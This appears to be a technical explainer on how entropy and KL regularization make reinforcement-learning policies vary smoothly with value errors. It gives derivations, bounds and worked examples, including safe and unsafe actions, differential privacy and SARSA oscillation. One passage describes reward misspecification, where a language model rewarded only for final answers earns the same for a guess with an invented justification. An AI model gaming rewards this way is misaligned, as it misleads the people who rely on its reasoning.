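# Entropy and KL regularization as a way to make policies vary continuously with value errors

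## Why a small value error can change a policy completely

Entropy regularization and KL regularization are closely related changes to the objective in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Without regularization, the program does best by always taking the action with the highest estimated value. An entropy bonus adds reward for choosing actions randomly, while a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty subtracts reward for departing from some reference behaviour. With either one, the program gives each action a probability, and those probabilities change smoothly as the value estimates change. Developers of large language models commonly add a KL penalty when they fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning.

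When the values of several actions each change slightly, the highest value also changes only slightly, but a different action may now have it. The reward a program can expect depends on the highest value, but its behaviour depends on which action has that value, so a small value error can change the behaviour completely.

### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (the program that acts) is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward R(s, a). It then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies this to language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between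 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

A policy, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted future reward of taking that action there and then following a given policy. If the agent follows the best possible policy from then on, the result is the optimal Q-value, Q⋆. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

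Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards.

A greedy policy always takes an action with the highest estimated Q-value. If the estimates equal the true optimal values, Q⋆, the greedy policy is optimal. Real agents have only estimates, which have errors because data are limited, a neural network generalizes badly, or the reward function is slightly wrong. The value error, ε, is the largest absolute difference between estimated and true Q-values over all states and actions.

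### Optimal values move smoothly with the reward

If the reward function is wrong by at most e everywhere, the optimal Q-values are wrong by at most e/(1−γ). This is a standard result, and Xu gives a short proof.

The two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have optimal Q-values Q₁ and Q₂, and D is the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂ at any state and action. We can bound D by subtracting one Bellman equation from the other. The reward terms differ by at most e. The future terms are maxima over numbers that differ by at most D, so the maxima also differ by at most D, and after discounting they contribute at most γD. Every difference between Q₁ and Q₂ is therefore at most e + γD. Since D is the largest of these differences, D ≤ e + γD, so D ≤ e/(1−γ).

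The map from rewards to Q-values is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The multiple is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. No smaller multiple works in general, because adding e to every reward raises every Q-value by exactly e/(1−γ). This uniform shift is harmless because it preserves the ranking of the actions. The ranking can change when errors raise the Q-values of some actions and lower those of others.

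### The greedy policy can jump

Xu shows that no comparable guarantee holds for the policy. The construction begins with a reward function R₀ under which two actions, a₁ and a₂, tie for best in some state s₀, and with a rule that happens to select a₁. It would be awkward to nudge the reward and then trace the effect through every future state, so Xu works backwards from the Q-values:

1. Add a small amount ε to the Q-value of a₂ in s₀, leaving the Q-values of the other tied actions alone. (With continuous states or actions, the addition has to fade out smoothly around that point.)
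2. Solve the Bellman equation for the reward: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]. This gives a reward function whose optimal Q-values are exactly the edited ones.
3. Compare the new reward function with R₀. The first term has moved by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so the reward has changed by at most ε(1+γ).

For every positive ε, a₂ is the only optimal action in s₀. As ε shrinks to zero, the new reward function converges to R₀, but the optimal policy still chooses a₂ in s₀ rather than a₁.

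Splitting the probability evenly among tied actions does not prevent this jump. Xu measures the jump with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If m actions tie and each has probability 1/m, the same perturbation moves all the probability onto one of them, a distance of (m−1)/m. This distance grows with the number of tied actions, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten.

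Claude Berge proved in 1959 that, under mild conditions, the maximum value of an objective is continuous in the objective's parameters and the set of maximizers is upper hemicontinuous. With finitely many actions, this means that a small enough perturbation cannot add a strictly worse action to the set of best actions, but it can abruptly remove actions from that set. Xu attributes the instability to this asymmetry, because a policy that relied on a removed action has to switch.

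The theorem also shows that the greedy action in a state cannot change while the value error ε stays below g/2, where the action gap g is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best. This is because the best action's value can fall by at most ε and any other action's value can rise by at most ε. Within that margin, errors do not change the greedy policy at all, so it is more stable than any smooth policy. But the margin can be very small in terms of reward errors. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, the e/(1−γ) bound rules out a change of action only for reward errors e below 0.00005.

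Xu argues that states with small gaps are common in language, where many continuations of a sentence are equally valid. Reisinger and Zhang (2020), in *Regularity and stability of feedback relaxed controls*, found the same difficulty in continuous-time control problems with finitely many actions. They add that it is hard to know in advance where two actions will perform about equally well, so a designer cannot simply keep the agent away from those regions.

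### A safe action worth 1.00 and an unsafe one worth 0.99

Exact ties may be rare among the outputs of a neural network, but near-ties have the same effect. Take a single decision between a safe action with a true value of 1.00 and an unsafe action with a true value of 0.99. A greedy policy with correct values takes the safe action every time. Now let the estimates be off by 0.01 each, in opposite directions:

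| Action | True value | Estimated value | Greedy probability, true values | Greedy probability, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The policy has changed from always choosing the safe action to always choosing the unsafe one, a total variation distance of 1, which is the largest possible. Opposite errors in the two action values would have caused the same change as long as each was larger than 0.005.

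Measured in reward, almost nothing has happened. The agent now earns 0.99 where it could have earned 1.00. This generalizes: for a greedy policy to prefer a worse action, the errors have to cover the true difference between the two actions, so a single choice costs at most 2ε. Over many steps such losses can accumulate. A bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994, restated in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), limits the total to 2ε/(1−γ). The loss therefore goes to zero with the error, even though the policy jumps. (It need not be small in absolute terms. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 2, which is no comfort if the values themselves are around 1.)

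None of this protects a property that the reward omits. Suppose the unsafe action causes damage that the reward function does not register. The policy change has then raised the frequency of damage from 0% to 100%. If the designers would count the damage as a loss of c, their real loss is 0.01 + c. No bound in terms of ε limits c, because ε measures only errors about the reward that the agent is trained on.

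Xu formalizes part of this by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing component. A policy that is optimal for the training reward is strictly suboptimal for the true reward if it reaches a state where some action is also optimal for the training reward but does better than the policy on the missing component. In Xu's example, a language model is rewarded only for its final answer, so a valid derivation earns the same as a guess with an invented justification. The proposition shows that there is a loss but doesn't limit its size. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which indefinitely optimizing a reward that covers only some of the attributes people care about can drive overall utility arbitrarily low. This result doesn't require any value error.

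The agent in the example seems never to have been safe in any meaningful sense. It took the safe action because of a margin of 0.01 that had nothing to do with safety, and an error in the other direction could just as easily have turned an unsafe agent into a safe one. The jump can also be useful. Xu points out that a small bonus for correct formatting can break a tie and make a model switch abruptly to the desired format. But a developer who tests one version of an agent and then retrains it on slightly different data would like the test results to still apply. With a greedy policy and small action gaps, they may not, and the agent's average reward will hardly change even if its behaviour does.

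### Flips in trained agents

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often the greedy action changes in practice in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). For two agents that learn Q-values for Atari games with neural networks, they compared the greedy actions in states from the agents' stored experience before and after a single learning update. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, it still changed in around 5% of states per update, so many of the changes were not improvements. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median estimate was 1,000, while the measured number was about one.

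Small action gaps explain some of this churn, which fell substantially when the researchers switched to a learning rule that widens the gaps. But most switches were not between actions with equivalent effects, and churn dropped dramatically when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear model, which suggests that large, noisy updates are also a major cause. Although the agents are now old, the experiment shows that greedy policies can keep changing in many states while the score stays level. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about separate training runs, which can end with similar returns but different behaviour.

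A bad policy change can also stop an agent from collecting the data that would correct it. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes an agent learning to navigate a small environment called Four Rooms with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy incrementally. The early value estimates were badly wrong in rarely visited regions. Updates based on those estimates steered the agent away from these regions, so it never gathered the experience needed to correct them. This case differs from the 0.01 flip because PPO's policy is not greedy and the errors were large, but the same feedback could make such a flip persist.

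### The regularized objective and the Boltzmann policy

Regularization removes the jump by changing what counts as the best policy. It needs two measures of randomness. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over the actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log |A|, when all |A| available actions are equally likely. The KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref is

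KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero only when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly as π puts more probability on actions that are rare under the reference. If the reference takes the safe action 99% of the time, a policy that always takes the safe action has a divergence of about 0.01 nats, and one that always takes the unsafe action has a divergence of about 4.6 nats. If the reference never takes an action, the divergence is infinite for any π that gives that action positive probability.

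For a single decision, the regularized objective is the expected value minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref)

The temperature τ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty (many papers write α or β). Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the maximizing policy without any calculus. They start from a candidate, the Boltzmann policy:

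π_B(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/τ)

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for Q gives

Q(a) = τ log( π_B(a) / π_ref(a) ) + τ log Z

Now substitute this for Q(a) in the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π‖π_B)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it equals zero only when π = π_B. So the Boltzmann policy is the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum value is τ log Z.

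The odds between two actions show how this policy treats ties:

π_B(a) / π_B(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( (Q(a) − Q(b)) / τ )

When two actions tie, the exponential is 1 and the odds are those of the reference policy, so no arbitrary rule is needed to choose between them. When an error breaks the tie slightly, the exponential moves slightly away from 1. The odds then change by an amount that depends on the size of the error relative to τ, and the policy doesn't switch abruptly from one action to the other.

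An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference is the uniform policy, with probability 1/|A| for every action. Putting that into the definition gives

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) log( |A| · π(a) ) = log |A| − H(π)

Subtracting τ times this divergence is therefore the same as adding τH(π) and subtracting the constant τ log |A|, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The Boltzmann policy then has probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), also called softmax. In sequential tasks, however, if the number of available actions varies between states or the policy influences how long an episode lasts, the subtracted terms add up to different totals for different policies and can change which one is best.

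For a sequence of decisions, the agent pays the penalty at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t) − τ · KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)) ) ]

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, note that the problem in each state is strictly concave for any positive temperature, so there is again exactly one optimal policy. Its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which comes in two parts:

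V(s) = τ log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) is the τ log Z from the single-decision case, computed separately for each state. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. Unlike ordinary Q-values, these Q-values include the KL penalties from later steps, but not the penalty for the current choice. The optimal policy still has the Boltzmann form, π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ ).

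As τ goes to zero, V(s) approaches the plain maximum and the Bellman equation returns to its ordinary form, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) observes for the entropy version. According to *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy then approaches an even split among the best actions. Xu calculated a jump of (m−1)/m for that even split, so an agent with a very low temperature can behave almost exactly like a greedy one even though its policy varies continuously with the values.

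## The case for smoothing: small value errors cause only small changes in behaviour

Continuity alone is a weak guarantee for the Boltzmann policy, because a continuous function can still be almost vertical. The stronger argument for smoothing is that a value error ε can change the policy by at most an amount that depends only on ε/τ, the ratio of the error to the temperature. This bound is the same for any number of actions and any action gap, so a designer doesn't need to know where actions are nearly tied, which was the difficulty Reisinger and Zhang raised about greedy control.

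### How far a single decision can move

Suppose that the estimates Q̂(a) in some state differ from the true values Q(a) by at most ε for every action. The Boltzmann formula, with the same τ and the same π_ref, turns the true values into a policy π and the estimates into a policy π̂. Dividing one policy by the other cancels the reference:

π̂(a) / π(a) = exp( (Q̂(a) − Q(a)) / τ ) · Z / Ẑ

The exponential lies between exp(−ε/τ) and exp(ε/τ). Z is a sum, and the errors multiply each of its terms by a factor in that same range, so Z/Ẑ lies in the range as well. Together they give the ratio bound:

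exp(−2ε/τ) ≤ π̂(a) / π(a) ≤ exp(2ε/τ)

No action's log-probability changes by more than 2ε/τ. The same bound holds for any set of actions, because the set's probability is the sum of its actions' probabilities, each of which obeys the bound.

Total variation distance takes one more step. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Z cancels from the odds and leaves one sum over the actions in the event, divided by another over the remaining actions. Each sum changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/τ), so the log-odds move by at most 2ε/τ. Probability rises most steeply with log-odds around even odds, so the worst case is an event whose log-odds go from −ε/τ to ε/τ. Its probability then changes by

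1/(1 + exp(−ε/τ)) − 1/(1 + exp(ε/τ)) = tanh(ε/2τ)

This is the largest possible total variation distance between the two policies. Since tanh(x) ≤ x for positive x, it is at most ε/(2τ).

These steps use only one property of π_ref, which is that it is the same for both policies. The same guarantee therefore holds for an entropy bonus, where π_ref is uniform, and for a KL penalty toward any fixed policy.

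In the earlier example, the safe action was worth 1.00, the unsafe action was worth 0.99, and errors of 0.01 swapped the two estimates. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the unsafe action's probability moves from 0.475 to 0.525. The greedy policy's total variation distance was 1, and here it is 0.05. (The unsafe action has nearly half the probability either way, which is a cost of smoothing and not a stability problem.) The example reaches tanh(ε/2τ) exactly, so no smaller bound could hold in general. Other temperatures give very different results:

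| Temperature τ | Probability of unsafe action, true values | Probability of unsafe action, estimates | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4975 | 0.5025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

At τ = 0.001 the error is ten times the temperature, and the policy flips almost as completely as a greedy one.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) explains that a softmax policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as a greedy agent that first adds independent Gumbel noise to each action's value. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28τ. At τ = 0.1 that is about 0.13, so an error of 0.01 seldom determines which noisy value is highest. At τ = 0.001 the noise is much smaller than the error, so the error nearly always determines the choice.

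The bounds are also somewhat loose, because only the differences between errors matter. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged. We can therefore replace 2ε in every formula with the gap between the largest and smallest signed errors in that state. For example, an estimator that is 5 too high for every action has ε = 5 but still produces the right policy.

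### Why the ratio bound matters for rare catastrophes

A total variation distance of 0.05 allows the probability of a catastrophe to rise from one in a million to about 5%. The ratio bound rules this out. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, no probability can grow by a factor of more than exp(0.2), or about 1.22, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe stays below 1.23 in a million.

For rare actions, the ratio bound is also nearly exact. Suppose the reference policy in the example takes the safe action 99% of the time. The two errors of 0.01 then raise the unsafe action's probability from 0.91% to 1.10%. The total variation distance is 0.002, far below the general bound of 0.05, but the ratio is 1.219, just under the bound of 1.221.

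This partly answers the earlier concern about damage that the reward function omits, which could jump from zero to c under a greedy policy. Under a Boltzmann policy, each outcome's probability grows by a factor of at most exp(2ε/τ), so the expected damage grows by at most that factor, however large c is. In the uniform example, it rises from 0.475c to 0.525c, an increase of about 11%. The total variation bound would permit an increase of 0.05c, which has no upper limit if c is unbounded. A developer who has measured how often one version of an agent causes harm can therefore use that measurement to bound the rate of harm for a version with slightly different values. The bound limits only the relative change, so if the first version causes harm often, the second will too.

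Privacy researchers use the same inequality. An algorithm that analyses personal data is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most a fixed factor, exp(κ). (Privacy papers write ε instead of κ, but here ε already means the value error.) *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) applied this idea to auctions, to limit each participant's effect on the outcome so that nobody would gain much by lying. Adding noise to the best price would work poorly, because a slight change in price can reduce revenue from optimal to zero.

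Their solution, the exponential mechanism, scores every possible output and selects one at random. In Ligett (2016), *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, the probability of output t for data set x is proportional to exp(κ · u(x, t) / (2Δu)), where u is the score and Δu is the most that one person's record can change any score. This is a Boltzmann policy with scores in place of Q-values and a temperature of 2Δu/κ. Changing one record amounts to a value error of at most Δu, and substituting Δu for ε and 2Δu/κ for τ in exp(2ε/τ) gives exp(κ), which is the privacy guarantee.

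A privacy engineer chooses the score function, can work out Δu in advance, and sets the temperature to get the desired κ. For an agent, the same calculation gives τ ≥ 2ε/κ. For example, keeping every probability within 10% of its original value when ε = 0.01 requires a temperature of about 0.21. But the agent's developer usually has no proven value for ε, and ε may not be small.

### From reward errors to policy changes

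The bounds so far start from an error in the Q-values, but a developer may only know something about the error in the reward. A reward error of at most e causes an error of at most e/(1−γ) in the ordinary optimal Q-values, and the same bound holds for Q-values that solve the soft Bellman equation. The soft equation differs only in using the soft maximum V(s), which is τ times the logarithm of a sum. If two sets of Q-values differ by at most D, that sum changes by a factor of at most exp(D/τ), so V changes by at most D. The ordinary maximum also changes by at most D, so the rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged.

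Using this as the value error in the bound for a single decision gives, in every state,

total variation distance ≤ tanh( e / (2τ(1−γ)) ) ≤ e / (2τ(1−γ))

Xu proves the simpler bound on the right for entropy regularization, and the derivation above extends it to any fixed reference policy. The log-probability of any action then changes by at most 2e/(τ(1−γ)).

The factor 1/(1−γ) can be large, and value errors can actually grow by that much. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two roads, and every reward is too high by e on one road and too low by e on the other. The errors add up to e/(1−γ) in opposite directions, which is the worst case for the choice. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, keeping the total variation distance below 0.05 requires a reward error of about 0.0001 or less. That is only about twice the error at which a greedy policy's choice could change when the action gap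 is 0.01. But the smooth policy's guarantee also covers states with smaller gaps, and an error slightly over the limit changes the policy only slightly more.

Xu's version of the result covers a model trained on several reward models, such as one for mathematics and another for safety. Xu assumes the model maximizes a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that can depend on the state. Since the weights add up to 1, the error in the average can't exceed the largest error in any single reward model. This bound assumes that the weights don't depend on the rewards. Otherwise, a small change in one reward model could also shift the weights, and the bound would no longer follow.

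The theorem also compares exact optima. Real training runs can stop before reaching the optimum, or end at different solutions because of random initialization, and e does not cover these differences. Xu acknowledges that the framework lacks systematic experimental tests of its quantitative predictions. The mathematics isn't in doubt, but it's less clear how much of the variation between trained models the theorem explains.

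### Errors over many steps

An agent's behaviour over a whole task is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. When we compare two policies in the same environment, the transition probabilities cancel. What remains is one ratio per step, each at most exp(2ε/τ), so over T steps

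probability under π̂ / probability under π ≤ exp(2Tε/τ)

The exponent grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Algorithms for Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) presents a counterpart in differential privacy, the composability theorem. In its basic form, the privacy parameters of several private algorithms run on the same data add up.

Total variation distance grows more slowly. For a single decision, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the KL divergence by KL(π‖π̂) ≤ ε²/(2τ²). The divergences of successive steps add, so the divergence between whole trajectories is at most Tε²/(2τ²). Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, which here is at most √T · ε/(2τ). The growth is slower because a trajectory is very unlikely to have the largest possible ratio at every step. On a typical trajectory, some ratios are above 1 and others are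 below 1, so they partly cancel.

With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Steps | Largest factor for any trajectory | Largest total variation distance between trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 490 million | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁸⁷ | 1 (no guarantee) |

Neither column is useful for a language model that writes a thousand tokens, but some safety properties are preserved much better. If π takes a catastrophic action with a probability of at most one in a million in every state, then π̂ takes it with a probability of at most 1.22 in a million in every state. Even if the two policies visit completely different states, the chance that π̂ takes the action at least once in 1,000 steps is at most about 0.12%. It is difficult to establish that π meets this condition in every state. Tests on the states that π usually visits wouldn't be enough, because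 π̂ may visit others.

The growth with T also assumes that the errors at different steps can be unrelated and all point in the worst direction. If they all come from one error in the reward for the complete output, they are closely related, and the dependence on length can disappear. Consider a language model that gets a single reward r(y) for its complete output y, with no discounting (γ = 1). The next state is just the current text plus the chosen token, so the soft Q-value of a token is the soft value V of the text that it produces. For the last token it is r(y). Each token's probability is its reference probability times exp((Q − V)/τ), and multiplying these together for the whole output gives

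π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (V(s₁) − V(s₀) + V(s₂) − V(s₁) + … + r(y) − V(s_{T−1})) / τ )

where s₀ is the prompt and s₁, s₂ and so on are the partial outputs. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After they cancel,

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (r(y) − V(s₀)) / τ )

This is the Boltzmann policy for a single decision in which each action is a complete output. If r is wrong by at most e, then V(s₀) is also wrong by at most e, and no output's probability changes by a factor of more than exp(2e/τ). With e = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, that factor is at most 1.22, whether the output has ten tokens or ten thousand.

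Whether the bound is 1.22 or 10⁸⁷ depends on the source of the errors. The cancellation requires exact optimization, which makes the values of all partial outputs consistent with the same reward. A network that estimates the value of each partial output, with separate errors at each token, gets only the weaker bound. If each token has its own reward, with an error of up to e, the error in the total can reach Te, so the bound again depends on the length.

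Randomness in the environment can also prevent the cancellation. When an agent calls a software tool or waits for a user's reply, the Q-value of its action is an average over the possible responses. The value of the response that arrives can be higher or lower than this average, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. On an unlucky path, the agent can repeatedly choose actions whose values are too high and then land in states where that error has disappeared. The ratio for such a path can keep growing with the number of steps even if no complete trajectory's reward is wrong by more than e. The length-independent bound is therefore a better fit for a model that writes one answer than for an agent that works through a long task.

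### The exact constant, continuous actions and continuous time

Much of the literature uses a looser constant than the one derived here. Gao and Pavel showed that the inverse temperature, 1/τ, determines the Lipschitz constant of softmax, and many later papers took the constant to be 1/τ itself. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proved that the correct constant is 1/(2τ) when the same norm measures changes in values and probabilities. This holds for every ℓp norm, including the sum of absolute changes, the Euclidean distance and the largest single change. Under the last of these, value errors of at most ε change any one action's probability by at most ε/(2τ), which agrees with the total variation bound.

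Nair also showed that the constant can't be smaller, contrary to an earlier claim of 1/(4τ). That smaller constant is correct if only one action's value changes, because the action's probability p then changes at a rate of p(1−p)/τ, which is at most 1/(4τ). But if all the other values move by the same amount in the opposite direction, the rate doubles. The worst case is an action with a probability of one half, as the safe and unsafe actions nearly were. In a numerical check with ten actions, two of them almost equally likely and the others very improbable, Nair found a ratio of 0.49999995 at τ = 1.

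When an agent such as a robot chooses from a continuous range of actions, the sums in the Boltzmann formula become integrals. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for this general case with any reference policy. If the two sets of Q-values differ by less than τ/2, the total variation distance between the resulting policies is at most about 0.61 times the difference divided by τ. The odds argument above also works with integrals. It gives a slightly better constant, 0.5, and doesn't require the difference to be less than τ/2.

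The theorem counts errors only where the reference policy has some probability. In one of the paper's examples, the action is a number between 0 and 1, the reward is 1 at exactly one half and 0 everywhere else, and the reference policy is uniform. The reference policy has zero probability of choosing exactly one half, and so does the regularized policy, so an error in that action's value would have no effect, however large. The same applies to a finite set of actions if the reference policy gives one of them zero probability.

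Jhaveri and colleagues use the bound to address a problem at low temperatures. As the temperature falls, the soft Q-values approach their limits, with a remaining error roughly proportional to the temperature. The ratio of this error to the temperature need not shrink, so the policy may not converge even though the values do. They therefore compute the values at one temperature, σ, and act at a higher one, τ, with σ/τ going to zero. The bound then goes to zero as well, and the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions, which for a uniform reference is an even split among them. Here the designer controls the error, and keeping it small relative to the temperature is enough to make the behaviour predictable.

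Continuous time is harder because the best action depends on the value function and its first and second derivatives. Reisinger and Zhang study a system that moves partly at random inside a bounded region and collects rewards until it leaves. The controller has finitely many actions and receives a bonus for randomizing, such as entropy. They prove that the regularized policy is Lipschitz continuous in the problem's parameters, including the dynamics, discount rate and rewards. They also show that when a policy computed for one model is used in a slightly different one, it falls short of the best regularized performance there by at most a constant times the size of the change.

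These results need stronger assumptions than the discrete ones. Random noise must act on the system in every direction, the region must have a smooth boundary, and the rewards and dynamics must vary smoothly with the state. The bonus must also satisfy a smoothness condition, which entropy does. A perturbation counts as small only if it is small in size and doesn't fluctuate sharply from one state to the next. The constant has no simple formula and depends on the temperature, the number of actions and the shape of the region, among other things.

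The dependence on temperature also looks worse. For discrete decisions, the policy's sensitivity grows in proportion to 1/τ as the temperature τ falls. Reisinger and Zhang's upper bound on the sensitivity of the value function and its derivatives grows faster than 1/τ², though the true sensitivity may grow more slowly. But some growth is unavoidable, because without regularization a small change in the rewards can cause a sudden change in the value function's second derivatives.

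## The case for smoothing during learning: stable fixed points and smaller losses

The bounds so far compare two policies, each computed from a fixed set of values, but a learning agent's values keep changing. Its estimates determine its policy, the policy determines which states and actions it experiences, and that experience determines the next estimates. If a small change in the estimates can flip the policy, the flip also changes the data, and the new data can push the estimates back. The agent may then never settle, even in a task with three states.

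### An agent that keeps switching roads

Geoffrey Gordon described such a case in 1996 involving SARSA, an algorithm that learns Q-values while acting on them. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward R, and chooses its next action a′ in state s′, SARSA moves the estimate Q(s, a) a small step toward R + γQ(s′, a′).

Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, rerun Gordon's example. The agent chooses between two roads, and the choice earns no reward. The next step earns −2 on the worse road and −1 on the better one, and then the episode ends. There is no discounting. The agent keeps a separate value for choosing each road, but a single value, w, for the second step on either road. Large tasks require this kind of sharing because they have too many states to store a separate value for each.

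Gordon's agent is nearly greedy. It picks a random road 10% of the time, so it takes the road with the higher estimate in 95% of episodes. The estimates then go round in a cycle:

1. Suppose the agent favours the worse road. The shared value w falls toward −1.95, the average of what the agent now experiences. The estimate for the worse road follows it down quickly, while the estimate for the better road lags behind because the agent seldom updates it.
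2. The worse road's estimate drops below the better road's, and the agent switches. It may switch back and forth a few times before w starts to rise.
3. On the better road, w climbs toward −1.05, and the better road's estimate climbs with it.
4. But w contains no information about which road earned the reward. Through occasional exploration, the worse road's estimate also creeps up toward −1.05. Once the two are nearly equal, a random fluctuation puts the worse road ahead, and the cycle starts again.

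The estimates stay within a bounded region, so this is not divergence. Researchers call it chattering or policy oscillation.

### Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but not a good one

A fixed point of the loop is a policy whose own value estimates lead back to the same policy. A greedy agent may not have one. De Farias and Van Roy proved in 2000 that at least one exists if the policy varies continuously with the estimates. Proofs of this kind rely on Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself sends some point to itself. The set of policies is compact and convex, and one pass through the loop maps each policy to a policy.

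*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. An agent goes left or right and passes through two more states on that side. Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. The agent has only two values for these four states, because the first state on each side shares a value with the last state on the other side. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, the best-fitting values are 3ρ for the first left state and 1 + ρ for the first right state. Left therefore looks better when ρ is above one half and right looks better when it is below, so a greedy agent alternates between the two forever.

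Now replace the greedy choice with a softmax policy. After one turn of the loop, the new probability of going right is

ρ′ = 1 / (1 + exp((2ρ − 1)/τ))

This gives ρ′ = 1/2 when ρ = 1/2, so ρ = 1/2 is a fixed point at every temperature. The curve's steepest slope has magnitude 1/(2τ). If τ is above 0.5, this magnitude is below 1, so each turn of the loop brings any two policies closer together and the agent converges to the fixed point from any start. If τ is 0.25, the agent instead ends up alternating between going right about 98% and 2% of the time.

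Perkins and Precup proved a general version of this in 2002 for a form of SARSA that evaluates each policy fully before changing it. The map from one policy to the next has a Lipschitz constant proportional to the size of the rewards times the Lipschitz constant of the policy, which falls as the temperature rises. If this product is small enough, the map is a contraction, and the agent converges to a unique fixed point.

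Smoothing can stop an agent from oscillating, but the fixed point can still be a bad policy, because smoothing can't restore information lost by sharing values. In the left-right example, the fixed point at any temperature is a coin flip that earns 1 on average, when going right would earn 2. With correct values and τ = 0.5, a softmax agent would go right 98% of the time. Young and Sutton also rearrange the rewards so that left looks better by exactly 1 whatever the agent does, although right still earns 2 and left 0. A softmax agent then has a single stable fixed point, where it goes right 27% of the time at τ = 1 and less than 0.005% of the time at τ = 0.1. In their experiments, Q-learning and two methods with softmax policies consistently converged to the inferior choice.

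### How much smoothing does SARSA need?

Standard SARSA is harder to analyse because it can change its policy after every step, before the estimates settle. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro proved in 2008 that it converges if the policy's Lipschitz constant is small enough. In *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zou, Xu and Liang (2019) showed that, under a similar condition, the expected squared distance from the limit after T steps shrinks roughly as log³T/T.

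Zhang and colleagues object that these conditions can rule out most useful policies. The version that Zou and colleagues analyse keeps the weights, and therefore the value estimates, within a fixed range, and the temperature has to be large relative to that range. The softmax policy then can't be far from uniform, so the agent converges but makes little use of what it learns. For example, with two actions and estimates that differ by at most a tenth of the temperature, neither action can have a probability above 52.5%.

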